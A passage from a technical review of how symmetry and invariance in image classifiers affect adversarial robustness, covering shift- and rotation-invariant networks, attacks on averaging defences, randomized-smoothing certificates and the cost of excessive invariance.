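Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what this does to robustness. They considered two classes of images and required a linear classifier to give every cyclic shift of a training image the same label. For an image with $d$ pixels, define

$$f_{dc}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,$$

which is the mean brightness times $\sqrt d$. They proved that a linear classifier can separate the classes, shifts included, only if every image in one class has a larger $f_{dc}$ than every image in the other. The widest gap that a linear boundary can leave between the classes is then the difference between the two closest values of $f_{dc}$.

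If the weights $w$ have length 1, the average of the score $w \cdot x$ over all shifts of $x$ is $f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x)$. The gap in score between one image's shifts and another's cannot exceed the difference between their average scores. The factor $f_{dc}(w)$ is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give every shift of an image the same score, so the gap then equals the difference between the averages.

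Their example has one image in each class. Both images have a grey background (value 0) and a single dot in the same place, white (value 1) in one and black (value −1) in the other. The images are a distance of 2 apart, so without shifts the best linear boundary is a distance of 1 from each, and an attacker has to erase the dot to reach it. With shifts, $f_{dc}$ is $1/\sqrt d$ for the white dot and $-1/\sqrt d$ for the black one, so the distance to the boundary falls to $1/\sqrt d$. For a 28×28 image this is 1/28, or about 0.036. If the attacker darkens every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than 1/784, the total brightness becomes negative and the classifier labels the dot black, although it is still plainly white.

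Invariance explains only part of this fall, and the rest comes from using a linear classifier. A white dot in one place and a black dot in another are $\sqrt 2$ apart, whatever the size of the image. A classifier that finds the nearest dot image, at any position, and copies its label is also shift-invariant, and an attacker needs noise of length at least $\sqrt 2/2$, or 0.71, to fool it. Requiring invariance therefore accounts for a fall from 1 to 0.71 at most.

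Some neural networks learn the same fragile boundary in this example, even though they are not linear. Singla and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel regression, a method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. When the training set is two opposite images, $x$ and $-x$, the curved parts of the two similarity functions cancel, leaving a linear boundary. A two-layer fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, learns the plane perpendicular to $x$. For the dots, that plane lies at a distance of 1 from each image. A two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position and averages their responses, learns a boundary that depends only on total brightness, if a certain matrix in the calculation is invertible.

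The convolutional network in this result is a Reynolds average. If the image wraps around at the edges, averaging a detector's response over all positions is the same as averaging a function of one small patch over all cyclic shifts of the image. Singla and colleagues also trained finite-width networks on the dots, and the distance to an adversarial example was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about $1/\sqrt d$ for the convolutional one.

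### Shift invariance in trained networks

On real data, Singla and colleagues attacked networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Fully connected and shift-invariant networks had similar clean accuracy on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but the fully connected networks were more robust to noise, especially strong noise.

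Their most controlled experiment varied the shift-invariance of a single network design. The network had one layer of 1,000 detectors, each as large as the 28×28 digit. With no padding, each detector fits in only one position and the network is fully connected. Padding the image by wrapping it around the edges lets the detectors slide further, and with enough padding the network becomes almost completely shift-invariant. The share of digits whose predicted label stayed the same under a random shift was 18% with no padding, 30% with 16 pixels, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. Robustness to noise fell as this share rose.

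Comparisons between well-known networks also link shift invariance to lower robustness, but they are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifts of the same photograph the same label 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was the most robust to noise. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 35% for AlexNet, 29% for a fully connected network and over 75% for the ResNets. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy, but they lost accuracy more slowly as the attack became stronger. These networks differ in much more than shift invariance, and the less accurate ones may have learned simpler functions that noise affects less. Singla and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation as the explanation, because AlexNet was also more robust than networks without it.

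### A report that symmetry helps

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports the opposite for quarter-turns. Its ten-layer network, in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter-turns, withstood noise on CIFAR-10 about as well as a network trained on adversarial examples, although its own training included none. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by at most the stated limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full limit in a single step, up or down according to the gradient.

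| Limit | Equivariant network, FGSM | Equivariant network, PGD | Adversarially trained network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.01 | 64.96 | 67.0 |
| 0.03 | 67.09 | 52.37 | 54.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.23 | 37.80 | 42.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.93 | 12.46 | not reported |

The paper's theory doesn't explain these numbers. One theorem shows that the gradient has the same length at every member of an orbit. This makes a photograph turned by 90 degrees exactly as hard to attack as the upright one, but both could still be easy to attack. The network's lower sensitivity along the symmetry directions doesn't help much either. The orbit of a photograph under quarter-turns is four separate points, so no small change moves along it. Even with rotation by every angle, the orbit is a curve, which covers only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change.

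The paper's other tables are much less favourable. In one test, the attacker added noise to images that already had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or fog. With the noise limited to 0.01, the ordinary network classified 7.3% correctly on average. A network with an added branch of rotation-equivariant layers reached 13.6%, but one with both rotation- and scale-equivariant branches reached only 3.0%, even though it was the most robust of the five networks on uncorrupted images. If symmetry caused the gains, adding the second branch should not help on one test and hurt on the other. At a limit of 0.04, the best of the five networks reached 0.23%. The corruption test did not include the fully equivariant network.

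The attacks are also a weak test. FGSM takes only one step, and the paper doesn't state how many steps PGD took. PGD can miss adversarial examples if it takes too few steps or if the network's gradients are misleading. Researchers usually check for this with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, but the paper doesn't report AutoAttack results. It would be remarkable for a network to nearly match adversarial training without seeing an adversarial example, so the figures of 73% and 65% should count as upper limits on its robustness until someone runs stronger attacks.

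### Training for rotations can cost robustness to noise

In *You can't have it all* (2020) and the later *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks on randomly rotated images, increasing the maximum angle in steps from 0 to 180 degrees in either direction. They then counted how often a prediction stayed the same after a random rotation and how often it did after a PGD attack.

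As the range of training rotations grew, predictions became more stable under rotation and less stable under noise. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with the full range of rotations changed its prediction on more than half of the images when the attacker could alter each pixel by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. The average distance from an image to the boundary between classes also shrank as the network became more invariant. The same trend appeared in the equivariant networks and in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

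Training on stronger noise made networks more robust to noise but also less stable under rotations and shifts. Training for one and then the other didn't solve the problem, because the network lost much of what it had learned in the first stage. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by adding noise to randomly transformed images and gradually increasing the difficulty of both. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that joint training is a compromise. Networks trained with its best method, which alternated between kinds of attack, were less robust than specialised networks in all but one of the settings tested.

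Kamath and colleagues also proved a trade-off between accuracy under small pixel changes and accuracy under rotation, for an artificial data set. Each image has a centre pixel that matches the label with probability $p$, and $d$ other pixels that each carry a faint signal. Together the faint signals identify the class at least 97% of the time, but changing each of these pixels by $4/\sqrt d$ makes the signals of one class look like those of the other. Rotation keeps the centre pixel in place and rearranges the rest. If $p = 0.9$, the theorem implies that a classifier with 95% accuracy under these pixel changes has at most 45% accuracy on rotated images. A classifier that uses only the centre pixel gets 90% on both. The trade-off arises because the faint signals are useful but easy to reverse. The proof adapts an earlier one about accuracy and noise that did not involve symmetry.

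None of this applies directly to a model averaged after training, because averaging doesn't change the base model's weights. It may apply indirectly, because people usually train the base model on rotated copies so that it handles them well. The loss of robustness to small changes may be smaller with quarter-turns, which are much easier for a network to handle than the random angles Kamath and colleagues used.

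### Attacking through the average

Some defences work because noise designed for one copy of an image often fails on another. *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2022) tested this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The model's accuracy was 77.3% on unmodified images and zero when a PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps. Mirroring the attacked images before classifying them restored accuracy to 74.3%.

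An attacker who knows that the defender mirrors the image can mirror it first, so Lindqvist also built a defence from a group of four transformations: leave the image unchanged, mirror it, invert its brightness, and do both. The network classifies all four copies, and the defence outputs a label that two of them share. The rule as described doesn't cover a two-against-two split. This defence had 78.3% accuracy on unmodified images and 65.3% when the attacker could change each pixel by 16 steps.

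But that attack still aimed at a single copy. The gradient formula shows how to aim at all of them:

1. Make every transformed copy of the current noisy image and run the base model on each.
2. Average the scores, and compute how strongly they favour the correct class over the others.
3. Compute the gradient on each copy, transform it back, and average the results.
4. Change the image a little in the direction that hurts the correct class, keep the total change within the limit, and repeat.

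Each attack step takes $|G|$ times as much computation as a step against the base model, and the defender's computation grows by the same factor. The gradient is exact because the group average involves no randomness. If the defender draws random transformations instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. If the defender takes a vote, which has no useful gradient, the attacker can use the gradient of the averaged scores instead.

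In a simple example with four copies, averaging doubles the noise an attacker needs. Suppose that each copy has a margin of 1, that the margin falls by 10 per unit of noise in the worst direction, and that these directions are perpendicular. Noise of length 0.1 is enough to fool the base model on one copy. Noise along the averaged gradient lowers the averaged margin by 5 per unit, so a length of 0.2 is enough to fool the averaged model. An attack on a single copy makes the defence look stronger, because noise of length 0.1 lowers the averaged margin only to 0.75. The accuracy of Lindqvist's undefended network was 34.3% under noise of length up to 0.5, 4.3% at 1.0, and 0.2% at 2.0. If every image needed twice as much noise, accuracy at 2.0 would rise to only about 4%. Lindqvist's defence scored 70.8% at that limit against attacks on a single copy.

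Lindqvist tried one attack on all four copies, adding up their losses, with a limit of 16 steps per pixel. The defence scored 75.6%, ten points better than against the ordinary attack. Lindqvist concludes that adaptive attacks fail because the network's outputs on the four copies conflict and mislead the search, but it is more likely that this attack was badly tuned. An attacker who knows the defence fully can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does less damage has not found the worst case. The sum of the losses may also be a poor target, since an attack can raise it by making the network extremely wrong on one copy while the other three still outvote it.

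Results from Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, also suggest that the gradient attacks missed changes that would have caused errors. It reduced the defence's accuracy to 49.0% with a smaller limit of about 13 steps per pixel. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient attacks had to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, and Lindqvist ran Square Attack on only 1,000 images. Still, the 75.6% figure is not good evidence that averaging or voting over four copies stops noise.

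### Why the results differ

An invariant classifier must give all members of an orbit the same label. If $x$ and $y$ belong to different classes, it can protect both of them only against noise of length up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min_{g \in G}\|gx - y\|,$$

half the distance between the closest members of their orbits. An unrestricted classifier can use half the distance between $x$ and $y$ themselves, which may be larger. If the data already contain every orientation, as microscope slides do, any accurate classifier has to separate the whole orbits anyway, and invariance costs nothing. With upright photographs, invariance gives up orientation as a clue, and the gap between classes may narrow.

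How close a network comes to this limit depends on which invariant features it learns. Singla and colleagues showed both outcomes on artificial signals of 2,000 numbers. In one data set, each class consisted of random patterns perpendicular to one another. In the other, one class consisted of waves with an odd number of cycles and the other of waves with an even number. They measured the average length of the noise needed to fool a fully connected network and a shift-invariant one.

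| Data and network | 50 patterns or frequencies per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random patterns, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance made the network two to four times easier to fool on the random patterns and two to three times harder to fool on the waves. The shifts of a single random pattern spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so an invariant network has to fit far more varied data. The shifts of a wave are all mixtures of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so they add no new dimensions. A linear shift-invariant classifier could not tell the two classes of waves apart, because each wave's values add up to zero, but the non-linear network could.

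A further test suggests that the gap between the classes matters more than the number of dimensions. Singla and colleagues gave all the patterns in a class a shared component, which widened the gap without reducing the number of dimensions. With 200 patterns per class, the noise needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 to 0.170 as this component grew from 0 to 0.3. With 50 patterns per class, the data had far fewer dimensions, but the noise needed was nearly the same (0.181).

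Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, traced the weakness to one kind of invariant feature. Their model, a classifier designed for a quantum computer, reads pixels along rings around the centre of the image, so rotating the image moves the pixels round each ring. Its predictions depend only on the group average of the quantum state that encodes the image. That average retains the mean brightness of each ring and how the brightness patterns on different rings line up.

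To find out which of these the model used, they shuffled the pixels within each ring, which keeps the ring's mean brightness but destroys the shape. Accuracy on digits fell from 84% to 35%, but on a two-class version of CIFAR it fell only from 76% to 69%, so there the model relied mostly on ring brightness. On that data it was also as fragile, roughly, as a model trained only on shuffled images. Ring brightness is easy to attack because tiny changes to many pixels add up, as with total brightness in the dot example. Removing it from the model's output made the model more robust on all five data sets, with little loss of clean accuracy. These were all transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs the noise on a different model and has no access to the target, so a direct attack might do more damage.

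A defender who faces both kinds of attack can train the base model on noisy images at all four angles, then average its outputs over those angles. Training gives the model what robustness to noise it can learn. Averaging preserves any of that robustness that holds at every angle and makes the attacker's choice of angle irrelevant. The evidence so far suggests that averaging adds little protection against noise beyond what training provides.

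## Can it be combined with a proof of robustness to noise?

Yes, the two can be combined. If a certificate shows that noise below a certain length cannot change an invariant model's prediction, it also covers that noise combined with any transformation in the group. The noise certificate is harder to get. For large networks, the main method is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many thousands of noisy copies of each input and covers only small changes.

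### From one ball to a whole orbit

Suppose that $f$ is invariant under $G$, and that a certificate proves $f(z) = f(x)$ for every $z$ closer to $x$ than $r$. Let $x'$ be any input that some member $g$ of the group moves to within $r$ of $x$. Then

$$f(x') = f(gx') = f(x).$$

The first step uses invariance and the second uses the certificate. The prediction is therefore the same as at $x$ for every input that a group transformation can move into the ball around $x$.

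If the attacker adds noise $\delta$ and then applies $h$, the result is $h(x + \delta)$. Undoing $h$ gives $x + \delta$, which is in the ball whenever $\delta$ is shorter than $r$. This works for any group. If the attacker applies $h$ first, the result is $hx + \delta$, and undoing $h$ gives $x + h^{-1}\delta$. This is in the ball if $h^{-1}\delta$ is shorter than $r$, which is true for any $\delta$ shorter than $r$ when the group preserves distances, as rotations and reorderings do.

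For example, let the input be the point $x = (10, 0)$ in the plane, with $r = 1$. The attacker rotates it by 90 degrees to $(0, 10)$ and adds $(0.5, 0)$, which gives $(0.5, 10)$. This point is nearly 14 away from $x$, far outside the ball. Rotating it back gives $(10, -0.5)$, which is inside the ball because it is only 0.5 away from $x$. A rotation-invariant model must therefore give the attacked point the same label as $x$.

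Scaling changes distances, so the argument depends on whether the noise is added before or after scaling. Suppose the model's output depends only on the direction of the point, not its scale. The attacker shrinks $x$ tenfold to $(1, 0)$ and adds $(0, 0.5)$. Undoing the shrinking multiplies the noise by ten as well and gives $(10, 5)$, which is 5 away from $x$. No scaling brings the point closer to $x$ than about 4.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If the attacker instead enlarges $x$ tenfold, the certificate covers noise up to length 10. In general, after scaling by $s$, it covers noise up to length $s\,r$, so an attacker who can shrink the input far enough needs almost no noise to get outside the certified range.

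### Randomized smoothing

One could take $r$ from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, as in the previous section, but the available bounds on that constant are very loose for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by treating the base model as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each.
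2. Run the base model on the copies and count the labels. The most common label is the prediction.
3. Use the counts to find a number $p$ that the true probability of this label exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above ½, the smoothed prediction cannot change under any noise shorter than $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

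The proof bounds how far the vote share can fall when the attacker adds $\delta$. Among base models with the same initial share $p$, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. That model's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above ½ as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Randomized smoothing resembles the Reynolds operator, since both average over changed copies of the input. The additions of fixed patterns to an image also form a group, because subtracting a pattern undoes its addition. But that group isn't compact, and a classifier invariant under all of it would give every image the same label. Smoothing uses Gaussian weights, which make the vote share change slowly as the image changes instead of staying constant.

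The radii are small. On ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues obtained these percentages:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A quarter-turn makes a far larger change. If it alters the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 0.3 of the brightness range on average, the change has a length of more than 100. No practical noise radius would cover that, so robustness to quarter-turns has to come from the group argument.

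The certificates also reduce accuracy and take time to compute. Cohen and colleagues trained the base model on noisy images so that it could classify the copies, but accuracy without an attack still fell from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds and about 100,000 runs of the base model. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 copies cannot certify a radius above $1.5\sigma$, and a radius of $4\sigma$ takes on the order of 100,000. Prediction alone is faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause refusals by adding noise within the certified radius that pushes the vote towards a tie.

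### The noise has to match the group

The orbit argument works only if the *smoothed* model is invariant, which an invariant base model doesn't guarantee. When the attacker submits $gx$, an invariant base model gives each noisy copy $gx + \varepsilon$ the same label as $x + g^{-1}\varepsilon$, because applying $g^{-1}$ to the first gives the second. The vote shares for $gx$ therefore match those for $x$ if $g^{-1}\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon$.

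Quarter-turns only move pixels, so they leave the noise distribution unchanged if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel. Turning a point cloud by an arbitrary angle mixes its coordinates, so the noise must be distributed the same way in every direction, as Gaussian noise with equal variances is. Independent uniform noise in each coordinate fails because, in the plane, it fills a square, which a 45-degree turn changes into a diamond. Noise of a fixed size never works for scaling, because the same noise distorts a smaller input more.

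Methods that adapt the noise to the input must also preserve the symmetry. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that the noise level may vary between inputs if it stays constant within each certified region. Smoothing then preserves the symmetry if the level is also the same across each orbit. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) stretches the noise along the directions in which nearby data vary. For a rotation-invariant model, the stretched shape would have to rotate with the input, which is unlikely if the shape is estimated from upright photographs.

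For a finite group, smoothing can also make the classifier invariant. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base model to be random, so the defender can rotate each noisy copy by a random multiple of 90° before classifying it. The probability of a label is then the average of its probabilities at the four angles, and estimating it takes no more model runs than ordinary smoothing. Averaging the scores over all four rotations of every copy takes four times as many runs but may give a larger radius. If the base model is right at three angles and wrong at the fourth, random rotations give a vote share of 0.75 and a radius of $0.67\sigma$. If averaging the scores gives the right label on nearly every noisy copy, the share is close to 1 and the radius is larger.

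Either way, only the true vote probabilities are exactly invariant. The system estimates them from random copies of the input, so two inputs in the same orbit can occasionally get different answers.

### Certificates that use the invariance

The orbit argument comes from *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022), which calls the result an orbit-based certificate. The paper proves that smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate preserves a model's invariance to rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings of points. For shifts, the certificate ignores the part of the change that moves all points together. If two points on a line move by 5.1 and 4.9, the change has a length of about 7, but subtracting the mean shift of 5 leaves (0.1, −0.1), with a length of 0.14, and only that has to be below $r$. For rotations, the certificate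 measures the distance after rotating the attacked cloud to match the original as closely as possible.

They then asked whether knowing about the invariance could prove more than this. Ordinary smoothing guards against the worst of all base models, but here the defender knows that the base model is invariant and can ignore the others. The worst remaining model decides by comparing two group averages of the form

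$$\beta_X(Z) = \int_G \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle gZ, X\rangle}{\sigma^2}\right) d\lambda(g),$$

one for the clean cloud $X$ and one for the attacked cloud. Here $Z$ is the noisy cloud that the model has to label, and $\langle gZ, X\rangle$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds them up.

For shifts, the orbit-based certificate is already the best possible, so knowing that the model is invariant doesn't improve it. The worst-case model has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change that remains after centring, and that model is itself shift-invariant. For rotations, knowing that the model is invariant does help. A flat boundary is not rotation-invariant, so the worst case is milder, and the tighter certificate is provably stronger unless the attacked cloud is an exact rotation of the original. Schuchardt and Günnemann didn't derive tight certificates for reflections or reorderings.

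The gain can be large when the noise is much larger than the cloud. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a cloud of length 0.01 and a vote share of 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covers enlargements that change the cloud by up to about 0.4, while the tight certificate covers changes of up to 0.73. But the noise nearly hides a cloud that small. When the cloud is large compared with the noise, a curved boundary is almost flat at the scale of the noise, so the advantage shrinks.

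Real data fall in this second case. The average length was 10.67 for handwritten digits stored as points and 19.17 for 3D shapes, and noise had to be far smaller than that to keep accuracy above 50%. Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random change of length 0.1 to each cloud, rotated it by up to 10 degrees, and smoothed with $\sigma = 0.1$. Ordinary smoothing could certify almost nothing once the rotation reached 2 degrees. This agrees with the formula, because a 2-degree turn moves an average digit by 0.37, and 10,000 noise samples at this level can certify at most about 0.32. The angle had almost no effect on the orbit-based certificate. With the cautious estimate that a valid certificate requires, the tight version certified no inputs that the orbit-based one missed, so the simple argument seems to be enough in practice.

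Their base models aligned each cloud to its principal axes and averaged the scores over the possible poses. The alignment can jump when two axes are nearly tied, but smoothing does not require the base model to be continuous. Near a tie, the model's predictions on the noisy copies may disagree, which shrinks the certified radius and lets the defender see the weakness.

### When the output should turn with the input

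A certificate of constant output is wrong for a model that predicts the path of a car from drone footage, since the path should turn when the drone does. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore redefine both sides of the comparison. They measure the size of an attack after undoing the best-matching transformation:

$$\hat d(x, x') = \min_{g \in G} d(x, gx').$$

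They prove that this is the largest distance that is the same for all versions of $x'$ and never exceeds the original distance $d$. On the output side, they undo the transformation that the attacker applied. A prediction is robust if $f(x)$ and $g^{-1}f(gx')$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every $g$ and every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ (here $\delta$ is an allowed output error, not noise). Choosing the best-matching $g$ for the output would be too lenient, because a model that applied random transformations to its answers would pass.

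If the model is equivariant, $g^{-1}f(gx')$ equals $f(x')$, and the new definition reduces to ordinary robustness. A defender can then reuse any existing certificate to cover a larger set of attacks. For networks that label the nodes of a graph, a certificate against changed connections also covers renumbering the nodes, so it covers every graph within a given *edit distance*, the number of connections one must add or remove after matching up the nodes. The certificate doesn't require computing this distance, which is NP-hard.

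Smoothing still needs compatible noise, but it now also needs a compatible way to combine the outputs. A majority vote works for labels. For predicted forces on the atoms of a molecule, Schuchardt and colleagues use the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs, because the ball rotates with the outputs. With atom displacements of up to 2 femtometres in total, the average certified change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's test error. Two femtometres is about a fifty-thousandth of the width of an atom, and they present the result mainly as protection against measurement error.

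They also consider groups that change distances, such as scaling. For these groups, one could require robustness around every transformed version of $x$ at once, but they think this is a worse generalisation of the usual definition because it no longer concerns a single prediction.

### Newer work

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* applies a related idea without smoothing. It proves that the margin and the gradient's length are the same across an orbit, so one robustness score applies to every orientation. That score, CLEVER, is estimated from sampled gradients, so it isn't a certificate. For point clouds, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies a radius by classifying many subsamples chosen by frequency. Its method doesn't rely on a group, but the orbit argument works for any certified region, so it would extend this one too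 if the final classifier were invariant.

Current research aims to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. A defender who needs assurance about a particular image would still want the kind that takes more computation. Failing to obtain a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, because smoothing uses only the vote share, and the model may be more robust than can be proved from the vote share alone.

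## Can a classifier be too invariant?

A classifier can be too invariant. An averaged classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so it must misclassify some of them if their true labels differ. Even when the true labels within each orbit agree, averaging can lower accuracy because it discards orientation, which is often a useful clue. Separately, networks that summarise their internal features too crudely can give unrelated objects identical scores.

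### A 6 and a 9

A printed 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. Suppose a base model gives an upright 6 scores of 0.95 for "6" and 0.05 for "9", and gives an upright 9 the reverse. Averaging the scores for each image and its half-turn gives both digits 0.5 for each label. Whichever label the tie-break picks, the averaged model gets every 6 or every 9 wrong. Averaging over all four quarter-turns doesn't help, because a 6 turned by 90 degrees looks the same as a 9 turned by 270 degrees.

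The attacker then doesn't need to search for a transformation that fools the model. If the model labels this orbit "6", the attacker can submit any 9 from it or turn a 6 upside down. The attack works every time because the scores are constant on the orbit. The guarantee of robust accuracy doesn't apply here because it requires each orbit to have a single true label, and this orbit has two.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove how much error is unavoidable. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of input $z$ and $y(z)$ its true label. An invariant model gives one label $c$ to a whole orbit $O$ and errs on every member with a different true label. Its error on the orbit is therefore at least

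$$k(O) = \min_c \sum_{z \in O,\; y(z) \neq c} p(z),$$

and its total error is at least the sum of $k(O)$ over all orbits. When an orbit contains two labels, $k(O)$ is the probability of the rarer one. A flexible enough invariant model reaches this minimum by giving each orbit its most common label.

If the ten digits are equally common and every 6 is an upside-down 9, a rotation-invariant classifier has an error rate of at least 10%. If 9s make up only 2% of the data, the minimum error rate falls to 2%. But an attacker can submit a 9 every time, so a low minimum on ordinary data offers no protection.

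An earlier version of the bound, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), assumed that all members of an orbit are equally likely. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) builds on the newer version. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the best invariant prediction is the mean of the true values on the orbit, and the unavoidable squared error is their variance.

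Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. The table gives the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten, all | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| Handwritten 6 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
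| Handwritten 9 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The invariant network scored slightly above the 90% bound on printed digits, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Those digits then lie in different orbits, and the network can learn to separate them. Handwritten 6s and rotated 9s differ more, so invariance reduces accuracy less on handwriting. Accuracy on handwritten 2s drops because a reflected 2 looks like a 5.

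Some research avoids the clash between 6s and rotated 9s by changing the data. For example, *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) leaves the 9s out of its rotated digits. A defender whose classifier reads postcodes can't do that, because it has to recognise every digit.

### Symmetries that hold only in part

A classifier can't be exactly invariant to small tilts only, though a defender might want that because a 6 tilted by 10 degrees is still a 6. If $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$, where $g$ is a rotation by 10 degrees, then applying the equation 18 times shows that $f$ gives a 6 the same scores as a 6 turned upside down, which is a 9. Any group that contains the 10-degree rotation also contains the half-turn, so the Reynolds operator can't average over the first without the second.

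A symmetry can also hold for some inputs and fail for others. Wang and colleagues therefore sort pairs of an input and a transformation into three types. Under a half-turn, a 0 stays a 0, which they call correct equivariance. A 6 becomes a 9, which is incorrect equivariance. A 4 becomes a shape that does not occur in the data, which is extrinsic equivariance.

Extrinsic equivariance does not create conflicting labels, but it can make the task much harder to learn. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never matched a real one. A network with built-in mirror symmetry could therefore tell left from right, but only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

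Learning the symmetry from data doesn't remove the risk. *LieAugmenter* (2025) reports that enforcing an invariance that doesn't exactly match the true symmetry can worsen predictions, even when the method has identified the group fairly accurately.

### Data with a usual way up

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) study *distributional symmetry breaking*, where some members of an orbit are more common in the data than others. They measure it by randomly transforming half of a data set and training a small network to tell the two halves apart. If all orientations are equally common, the network's accuracy is about 50%, no better than chance.

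They found strong preferences for certain orientations in data sets that researchers often use to test symmetric models.

| Data set | Transformations | Accuracy at spotting transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 (small molecules) | 3D rotations | 98.3% |
| ModelNet40 (3D shapes) | 3D rotations | 93.9% |
| QM7b (small molecules) | 3D rotations | 89.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Quarter-turns | 86.9% |

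The MNIST figure is close to the best possible accuracy of 87.5%. A quarter of the "transformed" digits are rotated by 0 degrees, so an eighth of all the test images are impossible to identify. Molecules have no natural orientation, but the software that generated the QM9 structures probably aligned them by default.

On ModelNet40, a network trained without rotations classified 78% of the original shapes correctly, and a version averaged over randomly sampled rotations classified 62% correctly. The unaveraged network's accuracy fell to 17% on randomly rotated shapes. Averaging therefore lowers accuracy by 16 points on the original shapes and raises it by about 45 points on rotated ones.

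Enforcing symmetry helped on molecules even though the data had a preferred orientation. When predicting the dipole moment (the separation of positive and negative charge) in the QM7b dataset, the ordinary network had an error of 0.100 atomic units. Averaging lowered it to 0.043, and a network with built-in equivariance reached 0.041.

Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether orientation predicts the answer. They predicted each shape's category from its orientation alone with 12.5% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 8.9% after random rotations. For the QM9 properties they tested, orientation reduced the error by only 2 to 5%. Small pieces of a molecule also have less of a preferred direction than the whole, and the network could spot rotated pieces of QM9 molecules only 65.9% of the time. This may explain why equivariant networks do well on molecules, but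 it is still a hypothesis.

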